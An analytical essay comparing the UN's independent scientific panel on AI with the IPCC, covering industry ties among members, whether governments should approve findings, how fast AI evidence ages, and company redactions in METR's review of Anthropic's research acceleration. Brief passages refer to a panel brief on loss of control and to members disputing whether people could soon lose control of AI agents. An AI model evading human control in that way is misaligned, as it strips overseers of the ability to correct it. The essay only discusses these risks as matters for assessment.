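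Two articles from the summer of 2026 argue that the panel's makeup has already affected its work. Tucker and colleagues complain that the first report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, whose integrity they do not doubt. Without an explanation of how the panel ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether it judged these risks the most important or had more people who study them.

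The list of general findings only partly supports this complaint. Of the eight, two are about how fast AI is advancing and about agents. Four are about who controls AI, who has access to it and what countries need to benefit from it. The last two cover human rights and the erosion of a "shared reality", which has been Ressa's theme for years. The report therefore reflects both co-chairs' interests. But a list of headings doesn't show how much depth or urgency each subject received, and it is reasonable to ask for an explanation of the ranking whichever side it favours.

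*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI, which describes AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, and does not mention the people who design and train them. Salvaggio fears that laws based on such a definition will make it harder to hold those people responsible. The omission is weak evidence that computer scientists have a blind spot, though a panel with more lawyers and sociologists might well have noticed it. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel's report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Bengio, a computer scientist, also told journalists at the launch that AI is "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives", according to a United Nations transcript.

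Several governments had a different worry. In June, India's delegate urged the panel not to focus only on risks, and to pay equal attention to how developing countries could use AI for health, education and farming. Ressa said members from the Global South had a strong voice in looking for such opportunities. The dispute therefore involves people who want the panel to study AI's benefits, as well as people who fear future systems and people who study present harms. A health ministry with too few doctors may most need an expert who knows which AI tools work in rural clinics.

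The two bodies could divide the work. The 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered, to focus on risks from the most capable systems. It names the UN panel among the bodies that consider the broader concerns. That division is sensible, but it makes the gaps in the UN panel's expertise more serious. If the panel also puts most of its effort into advanced AI, neither body will examine those subjects thoroughly.

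### Members who work for AI companies

The IPCC has had some authors from industry, including one from Saudi Aramco in AR7. But oil companies do not produce most of the evidence on climate change, and universities can measure ocean temperatures without their permission. In AI, a few companies build the leading systems, run many of the tests and decide what to publish. Oweke reports that governments widely agreed that the UN panel should be independent from big technology firms. He doubts that it can be, because four of the 40 members (identifiable from their biographies) have their main job at such a firm.

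| Member | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads its AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director working on the alignment and governance of frontier AI |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist; also a professor at Stanford |

Four out of 40 is 10 per cent, but this is a low estimate of the panel's business ties. Three more members have senior posts at other companies, which makes seven, or 18 per cent: Neznamov at Sberbank, Román Orús at Multiverse Computing and Awa Bousso Dramé at CoastGIS. Another four founded or co-founded technology businesses, which brings the total to 11, or 28 per cent. One of them is Jian Wang, who created Alibaba's cloud computing arm and now directs a laboratory in China. The wider figure shows how common business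 ties are in the field, but it is a poor measure of their strength, because a small consultancy creates a weaker conflict of interest than a job at Google.

The argument for including company employees is that they know things outsiders don't. Morse and colleagues write that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". A researcher who has seen unreleased systems can tell when a published result is out of date, or when a safety test would not work in practice. Without them, a panel could produce a report that company experts dismiss as naive.

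This argument is weaker for the four people the UN chose. Tadesse and Barral seem useful mainly for their knowledge of applying AI in development and medicine, and Salesforce is better known for business software than for frontier models. Nickel's work is the closest to the panel's hardest questions. No member's biography mentions a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. In any case, the panel's job is to assess existing research, and employees usually can't reveal confidential results. Current employees can offer informed judgement about published work, but so could former employees.

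The argument against including these members is that they assess their own employers. The panel's report warns that a few companies have too much power over AI, and that developers run many of the safety assessments of their own systems. An employee who agrees may be criticising the company that pays them, perhaps partly in shares. Most people in that position would try to be fair, but they might still phrase a finding more gently or put more trust in their own company's data. Oweke adds that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing employees' unfavourable research. An employee may reasonably wonder what would happen to them after a harsh report.

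A panel can draw on companies' knowledge without giving them a seat. Morse and colleagues proposed barring anyone with current industry or government ties, though not former employees, from the UN's main expert committee. Under their plan, none of the four could have joined. Industry would have had a separate advisory council and up to three places in each working group of 15 to 20 experts. The Safety Report comes close to this. None of its 33 writers lists a job at a company that develops leading AI models, but 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the draft. This seems the better design, because companies can correct errors and supply information, but the people who decide how to use their comments do not work for them.

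### What disclosure can and cannot fix

In June, the European Union's delegate asked how the UN panel manages members' ties to technology companies. Ressa said that, besides the continuing disclosures the resolution requires, the panel has confidentiality arrangements and strictly limits who can see its documents or attend its meetings. If somebody suspects undue influence, she said, members discuss it among themselves. These are real protections, but outsiders have to trust a process they can't see.

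Publishing the declarations would be easy. The European Commission already publishes biographies and declarations of interest for its own scientific panel on AI. If the UN did the same for its panel, readers could check whether someone with shares in an AI company had helped write about market concentration. Other members could also ask a colleague to stay out of a discussion, if the panel had a rule on when to do so.

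Such a rule would be hard to apply to the panel as it works now. All 40 members can read every working group's drafts and attend its meetings. Bengio explained that they agreed on this unanimously, to stop groups from overlapping or becoming isolated. This is a good way to bring disciplines together, but it means that keeping a company employee out of the relevant working group would achieve little. The panel would also need to bar that person from commenting on particular passages.

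Disclosure also does nothing about interests that a whole field shares. According to Oweke, industry heavily funds AI research, which steers researchers towards commercial uses and away from the effects on society. A professor with no company post may still depend on company grants or computers, or hope that a company will hire their students. If nearly everyone has such ties, declaring them won't help the UN find people without them.

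The evidence has the same problem. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel criticises developers for testing their own systems, but relies heavily on results from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. Removing every company employee from the panel would not change this. The panel could reduce the problem by stating who produced each important result and whether anyone independent had repeated it.

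### What head counts miss

These counts cannot show who influenced the text. Southern scientists became a larger share of the IPCC's authors over time, but a few northern countries kept a large share of the drafting and the senior posts. The same could happen on a panel of 40. Members ranked the seven working groups and chose where they could contribute most, and a volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly to make urgent decisions about the text, and any member could join its meetings.

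Open participation favours people who have time. Most members had two or three unpaid meetings a week on top of their jobs. A professor whose university reduces their teaching can do more of this than a laboratory head in Kampala who has to find money for staff. Companies may be the most willing to give employees the time. Bengio said that the facilitators had no extra say in the discussions. This may be true of their formal powers, but anyone who puts in extra hours revising a paragraph has some influence over it.

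Members' connections matter too. Three people belong to both AI bodies: Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, the last two as senior advisers to the Safety Report. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, counts four of the UN panel's members among its own. IDRC, Canada's development research agency, counts three as partners in an AI programme it runs with the British government. Ideas can spread through such connections. The "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers, a central idea in the UN panel's report of July 2026, was already prominent in the Safety Report that February. Bengio may have brought it to the panel, or other members may have found it convincing on their own.

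Better data would not be hard to collect for a group this small. The most useful would be:

- who belonged to each working group and to the editorial group, and how often they attended;
- successive drafts, with the comments on them and the names of the people who made them;
- how many of the report's references are to members' own work, and whose;
- which members had written papers together before they joined, as Hughes and Paterson mapped for the IPCC.

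Outsiders could begin on the last two now, because the panel has published its members' names and its references. The report cites, for instance, a chapter by Livingstone on generative AI and children's rights. Citing a leading expert on the subject is reasonable, but a full count would show whether the report relied on a few members' research as heavily as Working Group III's did in 2014. The panel would have to release the drafts and comments, which would also help show whether members from outside computing, or from poorer countries, had changed any of the findings.

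## Should governments approve what an AI panel says?

No government approves the findings of the UN AI panel. When Guterres presented the panel's first report in July 2026, he called the panel the "first global, fully independent scientific body" working to close the gap in knowledge about AI, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Governments could have copied the IPCC's approval sessions, and some researchers had advised them to adopt at least part of that process. The IPCC's record suggests that governments were right to do without line-by-line approval, but that they lost something useful by giving themselves no regular role in choosing the panel's questions or commenting on its drafts.

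### How the panel became independent

The first draft of the UN resolution, dated 19 March 2025, had two tiers. According to Morse and colleagues, the General Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity, and the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to oversee the reports. The resolution that governments adopted that August replaced both with a single panel of 40 experts.

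Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries' bloc, recalls that independence from governments was contentious. The bloc wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. The Global North opposed any such link and largely got its way. Governments can vote on the list of members, but they have no standing body through which to guide the panel's work.

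By Oweke's account, the developing countries asked for much less power than the IPCC's member governments have. Guidance on administration and governance might have resembled the IPCC plenary's power over procedures, but not its power over summaries. Oweke was a negotiator for one side, and he does not explain why rich countries resisted even that.

Ressa gave a slightly different account in a briefing to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to the UN transcript, she said independence had been contentious because the Global South knows what it means to depend on systems it did not build and cannot inspect. That is a good reason to want a panel free of the companies that build AI, which both sides wanted. It could also be a reason for developing countries to want some say over the panel, and the two sides disagreed about that.

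The United States voted against appointing the panel in February 2026 and called it an overreach, even though no government could edit its reports.

### What governments might gain from approval

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), published a year before the resolution, makes the fullest case for involving governments. It draws on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It proposes that scientists and governments produce the UN's reports together over several years, much as they do at the IPCC. It argues that the negotiations would be valuable in themselves, because the officials involved would also be working on AI policy at home and in other international talks.

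They accepted that this would be slow and would make the science less independent, so they proposed a second, yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, written by independent academics under another organisation. Pouget's *The Science of AI Is Too Important* makes a blunter case against relying on scientists alone, arguing that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance".

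The UN created a panel of scientists that reports every year instead of following this plan. The International AI Safety Report continued separately, and Bengio has led both. There are now two independent assessments of AI but no intergovernmental one.

The IPCC's experience gives the irrelevance argument some support. Governments review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement every five years, and *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) points out that they formally recognise IPCC reports as "the best available science" for that review. Saudi Arabia and India would probably have been much less willing to give that status to reports they had played no part in.

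But a government that agrees to a finding doesn't have to act on it. Bremer and Wagner report in *A Model at its Limits* that many people inside and outside the IPCC see a persistent gap between its huge scientific effort and meaningful political action. Two months after approving the 2018 report on 1.5°C, four governments refused to let a climate conference "welcome" it.

Independent reports can also matter. Pouget and colleagues themselves cite the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government. UN bodies took up its findings although it had no formal connection to them. But it had the backing of a large government from the start, which may have helped.

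Governments' ownership of the findings also matters less when they have nothing to negotiate. The IPCC's approved findings are influential partly because the same governments then bargain over emissions, and delegates can remind each other of what they accepted. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is for exchanging views, and its co-chair from Estonia told the opening session that it aimed to understand differences better, not to eliminate them. If governments ever negotiate a treaty on AI, their agreement to the underlying science would become more useful, but they would also have more reason to fight over the wording, as they did at the IPCC.

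A second benefit is that officials learn by reviewing drafts. To comment on a long technical report, someone in a ministry has to read it, ask colleagues in other departments and work out what it means for the country. Erlend Hermansen, who took part in a roundtable held by Hughes and colleagues, thought this work gives a government a sense of "ownership" before any approval session. Some developing countries cannot afford their own scientific assessment, so the international report also has to serve as their national one. The same is likely to be true of AI, since most governments have few people who can judge what the leading systems do.

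How much governments learn depends on who reads the report. Most IPCC Focal Points work in environment or climate departments or weather offices, which may have little influence over a finance ministry. A digital ministry asked to review an AI report could likewise struggle to interest the labour or health ministry.

Approval can also give poorer states a voice, and at the IPCC it sometimes has, as in the dispute over putting a lower value on lives in poor countries. But most of the IPCC's members take little part in its decisions. Hughes and colleagues add that delegates who travel on money from the IPCC's trust fund may have to leave when a session overruns, which is often when the hardest questions are settled. Delegates from poor countries can therefore miss the decision after attending five days of talks.

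### What approval would cost an AI panel

The approval session takes up little of the time needed to produce an IPCC report, though critics often blame approval for the panel's slowness. Working Group I's part of AR6 took more than four years, and only about three months of that passed between the final draft and approval. The sessions also rarely fail. In an interview about the IPCC that SpaceDaily carried in December 2025, the interviewee said that governments had failed to approve a summary only once, in 1995, and had to pass it to another session.

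Three months would still be a quarter of the cycle for a panel that reports every year. The deadlock over AR7's timetable is a more worrying precedent, though the UN panel's annual deadline helps prevent a similar one.

Deletions would do more damage. In AR6, governments disagreed about a reference to the "phase-out of fossil fuels". According to *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, China suggested replacing it with a phase-down of unabated coal power and a phase-out of inefficient subsidies, while Saudi Arabia and India preferred to remove the phrase. Working Group III's approved summary uses "phase-out" only once, about facilities with high emissions. In December 2023, the *Guardian* reported that the president of that year's UN climate summit had said there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels. An approved sentence might not have prevented the remark, but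 it would have given his critics an easy reply.

At Working Group III's Berlin session in 2014, governments fought hardest over comparisons between countries and judgements of their own agreements. An AI report contains a lot of both. Half of the general findings in the UN panel's first report concern who controls AI and who can benefit from it, and the panel also has to assess how well governments' rules work. Its subject matter is therefore closer to Working Group III's than to that of Working Group I, where approval has done little harm.

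Uncertain evidence adds to the risk. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests can most easily dilute a text where scientists are estimating the likelihood of future events, and note that critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Much of what governments want to know about AI depends on such estimates. When a delegate wants to soften a sentence, an IPCC author can point to a century of temperature records, but an expert on AI agents may have only two years of tests, most of them on models that companies have since replaced.

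Under a consensus rule, the United States and China could each block a statement about their own companies. But governments' interests could be hard to predict. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues thought that the United States and Britain might object if a broad report diluted the discussion of risk. By February 2026 the American government was accusing the UN of trying to stifle AI. Over several years of negotiating a text, one election could change what a major government would accept.

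Countries without leading AI companies might also want to soften the findings. Ireland's adviser to the interim Safety Report recorded a concern that its tone was "excessively negative", and India has urged the UN panel not to dwell only on risks. These are reasonable opinions, and the experts may sometimes deserve the criticism. But a government with a veto could remove a finding without showing that it was wrong.

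The American government could also stay away, as it has from the IPCC since 2025. The remaining governments would then approve a text on AI without the country whose companies build many of the most capable systems. This would avoid an American veto but lose much of the political support that approval is supposed to bring.

The UN panel would also be more vulnerable to government cuts than the IPCC. When IPCC delegates cut a finding from a summary, it remains in the underlying chapters, where a determined reader can find it. The UN panel's first report was short and did not summarize a longer one. If governments had been able to delete a paragraph, the public might never have known that it existed.

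Experts can lose findings when they seek consensus, even if governments don't have to approve the text. Ressa told the General Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that members had found it remarkably easy to agree across national lines on most issues. Tucker and colleagues object that the resulting consensus hides the disagreements the panel is supposed to document. Government approval would add a second filter. It would be better for the panel to say which stronger claims some members supported and why others did not.

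### Designs in between

Governments can take part without having a veto, as they do in the UN's long-running Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). They supply it with data, commission its reports and review the drafts, but do not approve them. The General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which gives them some official standing.

Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well. Radiation science is fairly stable, UNSCEAR avoids economic benefits and safety standards, and its scientific committee has only 31 member countries. These differences are real, but they mostly show that AI is a more political subject, and the IPCC's approval sessions have done the most harm on its most political subjects. Even if UNSCEAR's method worked less well for AI than for radiation, it could still work better than government approval.

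Some of the IPCC specialists who advised Hughes and colleagues reached a similar view. Hughes and colleagues were writing for the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, who had to decide whether it needed an approved summary. Several participants thought that governments would feel committed enough if they approved the outline and reviewed the drafts. De Pryck suggested that this could leave the authors with the "last word in terms of recommendations". De Pryck does not think a panel can escape politics, however, and argued in *Why the IPCC Can’t Escape Climate Politics* (2023) that the IPCC should accept its political role or become obsolete.

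This design would keep most of the learning and remove the late-night deletions. But governments might review drafts less carefully if they knew they could not block the result. Hughes and colleagues describe review partly as preparation for the approval session, and many governments at the IPCC do little of it even with that incentive. Governments can also misuse power over the outline. If a government keeps a subject out, it does not have to delete anything later, and readers see no trace of the decision. For an AI panel, it would be safer to let governments propose questions and comment on the outline, but leave the final choice to the experts.

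Morse and colleagues wanted governments to have more power than that. Their April 2025 plan would have given the UN panel an advisory council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three years. Each region would have had at least three or four seats, and by custom the leading AI countries would always have had a place. The council would have approved the list of experts and the annual report. Any member could have added a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would have required a two-thirds majority. They took the idea partly from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 35-member board makes important decisions this way.

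If all 40 members voted, an amendment would need 27 votes. A two-thirds rule would probably have prevented the deletion of the income groups in Berlin. Thirteen of the 107 governments that attended registered reservations about them, and deleting the figures would have required 72 votes. Under the plan, working groups would also have published their own reports twice a year, a layer the UN panel lacks. If the council cut a finding from the annual report, readers could have looked it up in one of those.

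Voting is risky because a large majority could overrule the experts. IPCC authors can in practice refuse to include a false sentence, even though delegates can delete a true one. Under the Oxford plan, however, 27 governments could have inserted a claim that the scientists thought wrong. Fourteen could have blocked approval of the whole report, and might have used that threat to bargain over its contents. The plan would have been safer if the experts could have vetoed any wording that the evidence did not support.

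A council of 40 would also have left 153 UN members without a vote. Few governments are active at the IPCC, so this is less of a loss than it seems, but the excluded countries might have disagreed.

| Body or proposal | Governments' part in the text | What one objecting government can do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Approve every line of the summary by consensus | Hold up a sentence until others reword or drop it |
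| Plan by Morse and colleagues | A council of 40 states amends and approves by two-thirds majority | Add a footnote, if it sits on the council |
| International AI Safety Report | Advisers whom governments nominate comment on drafts | Have its adviser's dissent noted |
| UNSCEAR | Review drafts without approving them | Comment |
| UN AI panel | No formal part | Respond after publication |

The most promising change for the UN panel would be to send a full draft to every government, publish the comments with the panel's replies, and print any remaining dissent beside the finding it concerns. Ireland's note in the interim Safety Report shows that printing dissent does little harm. Readers learned that one country's adviser disliked the tone, and the findings stayed the same. A government that objects would have to give its reasons in public, which is more than a delegate in an IPCC contact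 group has to do.

### How governments received the first report

The UN lets governments respond to the panel's annual report after publication, in a separate political forum called the Global Dialogue. The panel's co-chairs present the report there and also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. When Guterres opened the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026, he said that the panel will provide the evidence and that the Dialogue must give the world direction, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* transcript.

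Guterres used the report in this way. He drew three warnings from it, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of a shared truth. He then proposed measures that the panel's mandate does not let it recommend, including a pledge that no company should release a system that children can use until it has tested the system for child safety. This is a fair example of how an independent report can feed into politics, though Guterres was always likely to use the panel's work because he had put forward its 40 members himself.

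Governments' views are harder to judge. *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026), an observer's account from CUTS International, calls the panel's presentation a central highlight of the first day. In its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union said that the preliminary findings made an important contribution to the Dialogue and that the panel must be able to work "fully independently, free of any external pressure or influence". Europe's praise is weak evidence that governments have come to support the panel's independence, because rich countries had argued for it from the start.

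Praise from the other side of the negotiation would be more convincing. Uruguay spoke for the developing countries' bloc at the June briefing, but its delegate first welcomed "such an impartial panel" on behalf of Uruguay alone. The report came out twelve days later, so the delegate was commenting on the panel, not its findings.

Other governments had less to say about it. On the second day in Geneva, ministers from Germany, Chad, Thailand, Indonesia, Chile, the Maldives and Rwanda spoke shortly before or after the EU's representative, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* transcript. None of the seven mentioned the panel, though Germany endorsed the EU's statement. They talked mainly about their own national plans, and several asked for more computing power, training and money. They had only a few minutes each and may have had other priorities.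 Still, officials like these would have known the report well if their ministries had spent the spring reviewing it.

The Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs' summary focuses on unequal access to AI, the need for skills and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. The panel's report covers all of these, but governments had raised most of them at the UN well before the panel existed, so the overlap does not show that the report changed anyone's mind.

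## Can the IPCC's way of assessing evidence keep up with AI?

The IPCC's process would be too slow for an AI panel even if governments had no say over the text. Working Group I spent 51 months on its part of AR6, nearly all before the approval stage. That delay is usually acceptable for climate findings, because the warming of the past century will look much the same in five years. A finding about what AI models can do may be out of date before the authors finish a second draft. The new AI panels work faster, but that leaves them less time for review, and they depend on companies for much of their evidence.

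### One exam, 22 months apart

Scores on a single test show how quickly an assessment can age. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Each question has a definite answer that a quick internet search will not find. In January 2025, OpenAI's o1 model had the best score on the full set, at 8 per cent.

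All reported scores were still below 30 per cent around the middle of that year, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2 per cent for the company's newest public model.

| Date of the latest evidence | Best score | What an assessment could fairly conclude |
|---|---|---|
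| January 2025 | 8% | Models fail almost all of these questions |
| Mid-2025 | Under 30% | Models fail most of them but are improving fast |
| November 2026 | 74.2% | The best model answers about three quarters |

Working Group III had about six months between its deadline for new papers and the approval of its 2014 report. If an AI panel with a similar gap had stopped collecting evidence at the end of June 2025 and published its report at the end of December, it would have written that no model had reached 30 per cent, which was true at its cut-off date. A minister reading the report in November 2026 would have concluded that AI fails at least seven in ten such questions, when the best model was failing about one in four.

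If the panel had accepted only peer-reviewed articles, it would have had to leave the test out, because *Nature* did not publish the peer-reviewed version of the paper until 2026. If the panel had begun work in January 2025 and taken as long as Working Group I did, it would finish in April 2029. By September 2026, the test's makers had already released a refined version with 1,000 questions.

The jump from 8 to 74.2 per cent exaggerates the progress. Anthropic's model could use software tools, while Phan and colleagues describe no tools in their tests. They had also rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research group, suggested that around 30 per cent of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers partly confirmed this. Finding faults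 like these takes time, which is a reason not to rush every assessment.

The imaginary panel could have helped its readers without working any faster. Phan and colleagues had written that models could plausibly pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025, and had warned that a high score would not on its own show that a model could do research independently. A report that gave the score, its date, the trend and those two remarks would still have been useful in late 2026.

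### What faster reports gain and lose

The three rounds of outside review for Working Group I's report were open for at most eight of the 51 months it took to produce. Much of the rest went on writing, meeting and dealing with 78,000 comments, and the pandemic also caused delays. The UN AI panel's first report had about 35 pages of main text, and a draft of that length should attract far fewer comments. The panel could give outside experts a month to criticise a draft and still publish every year. This would have been hard for the rushed first report, but it should be possible for later ones.

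Even a yearly report is too slow for some purposes. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by an average of three percentage points a month between January 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, the best score listed in an annual report would be about 36 points too low by the time the next one came out.

Short briefs can cover new developments sooner than full reports can. The UN panel's brief on loss of control came out only months after the Hugging Face break-in. At Working Group I's pace, a report on the subject would have come out in late 2030.

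A brief may go without outside review, and if the panel releases it unedited, outsiders may have no chance to object. Review doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the glacier error in AR4 remained despite two reviewers' comments. A panel that publishes often can also correct a mistake in its next brief, though a correction rarely reaches everyone who read the original.

Some of the UN panel's subjects don't need such fast reporting. Researchers may take years to find out whether a law has reduced online abuse or whether AI tutors help children learn, and a panel gains little by reporting on such questions every few months. The panel would do better to keep AI systems' test scores and similar measurements in a dated online table, with frequent updates and light checking. The annual report could then concentrate on causes, effects and policies, where outside reviewers are most likely to improve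 the text.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Much of the IPCC's evidence has come from outside peer-reviewed research, even though its reputation rests partly on using such research. According to the InterAcademy Council, peer-reviewed journal articles made up only 36 per cent of Working Group III's references in the third assessment. That group assesses ways of cutting emissions, so it also needs material from governments, energy agencies and companies, and journals seldom publish such material.

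AI panels rely even more on such sources. They use preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and documents in which companies describe their own models. The International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer-reviewed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that the report's writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how open it is about methods, limitations and opposing views. Public health has a stricter system, called GRADE, which rates the evidence before officials base a policy on it.

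More papers would not solve the problem. Companies have basic information about what people use AI models for, but there was very little public evidence on this in 2025, even though NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions that year.

Secrecy is a more serious weakness than the lack of peer review, because anyone can read a preprint and try to repeat its results. The best recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about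 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI caused most of the increase.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Evidence this ambiguous particularly needs a second group of experts to examine it.

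British MPs have tried to see the full report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic in November 2026 about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

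The UN panel is unlikely to do better. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that firms would voluntarily report to a trusted panel. Anthropic opened its records to an evaluator it trusted, but did not let the evaluator publish most of what mattered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal for the American Congress to subpoena the company, which no UN panel can do.

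A panel that uses only public evidence may reach a different conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument untenable.

Company documents can also give the wrong impression without containing a false statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. According to the public version, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in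 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A panel that accurately quoted the public version that August would still have left governments too relaxed.

METR (2026) had already found in May that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because its staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

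A panel could follow METR's example and say what evidence it could not publish. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If the UN panel marked every finding that depends on evidence only a company and its evaluator have seen, readers would know which findings they have to take on trust.

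Companies could also show confidential data to a few panel members. Those members might catch mistakes, but everyone else would have to trust them, as they now have to trust METR. The panel would also need to keep the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future, and a panel in the same position might word its findings too cautiously. Outsiders have no way to find out whether METR has misread the redacted data, whereas critics could trace the IPCC's mistaken glacier claim to a public WWF report.

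### Should a panel look for consensus?

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, believes that AI policy lacks an organised way to build consensus, and that the IPCC shows how to provide one. He thinks the Safety Report collects and summarises evidence well, but, writing before the UN panel existed, he argued that nobody was getting experts to agree on what the evidence means. He wants the NeurIPS conference to take this on because it has scientific standing and attracts so many AI researchers. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

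He wants NeurIPS to copy the IPCC's habit of reaching agreement through long discussion instead of voting, and its use of a fixed vocabulary to describe remaining uncertainty. NeurIPS could start cheaply, with a working group that meets throughout the year and presents its conclusions at the conference. It could also invite papers that survey expert opinion or explain why studies conflict, and hold debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

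The proposal's main strength is its choice of questions, many of which people could settle even if they disagree completely about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Bommasani would begin with technical questions that are delaying policy, such as which tests of AI models are reliable. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", but experts have not agreed on what those methods are. He would also look at how a law should decide which models to cover. An executive order under President Biden set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Some researchers favour such thresholds, some think computation is a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with different measures.

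NeurIPS is a less convincing choice of host. Bommasani acknowledges that it relies heavily on AI industry funding and that many attendees work for companies. He thinks it can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But those rules only need to keep a reviewer away from a particular paper, whereas a statement about which tests regulators should trust would affect every developer attending. The conference would also draw mainly on AI researchers, when the UN panel already has too few economists, lawyers and sociologists.

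Bommasani also uses "legitimate" more narrowly than Cash and colleagues. For him, a process is legitimate if the participants are experts and other scientists can easily join. Cash and colleagues cared whether the people affected regard it as fair. NeurIPS could meet Bommasani's definition and still give a government that took no part little reason to accept the result.

Consensus can also hide the worst possibilities. Bommasani cites critics of the IPCC, including the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer, who argue that its authors concentrate on expected outcomes because those are easiest to agree on. In the IPCC's 2007 report, the projected range for sea-level rise left out any future acceleration in polar ice-sheet flow because the authors thought the science too limited to estimate it. A government planning sea walls would have wanted to know about that possibility even without a reliable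 number. In AI, as Bommasani admits, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a panel that reports only what everyone accepts will say least about those risks.

Some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani argues that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely and reached consensus only after a sustained effort. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate scientists had decades of accumulated measurements, whereas many AI test results concern models that companies soon replace.

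His stronger replies are that people with opposed views of the future can agree that the field needs better measurements, and can agree on how to study a dispute. The Safety Report found a broad consensus that experts should judge the openness of an AI model by its "marginal" risk, meaning the danger that openness adds to what already exists, even though they disagreed about how large that risk was. But governments will also ask how great the danger is, and agreement on how to investigate it does not answer that.

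Tucker and colleagues' complaint about hidden disagreement matters most here. If some members of the UN panel think people could soon lose control of AI agents and others think this very unlikely, the report could set out both positions, the reasons for each and the evidence that might change their minds. METR does this on a small scale. Its main measurement for Anthropic gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, but the figure was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that the company tunes its models less closely to the tests, and did not choose between them.

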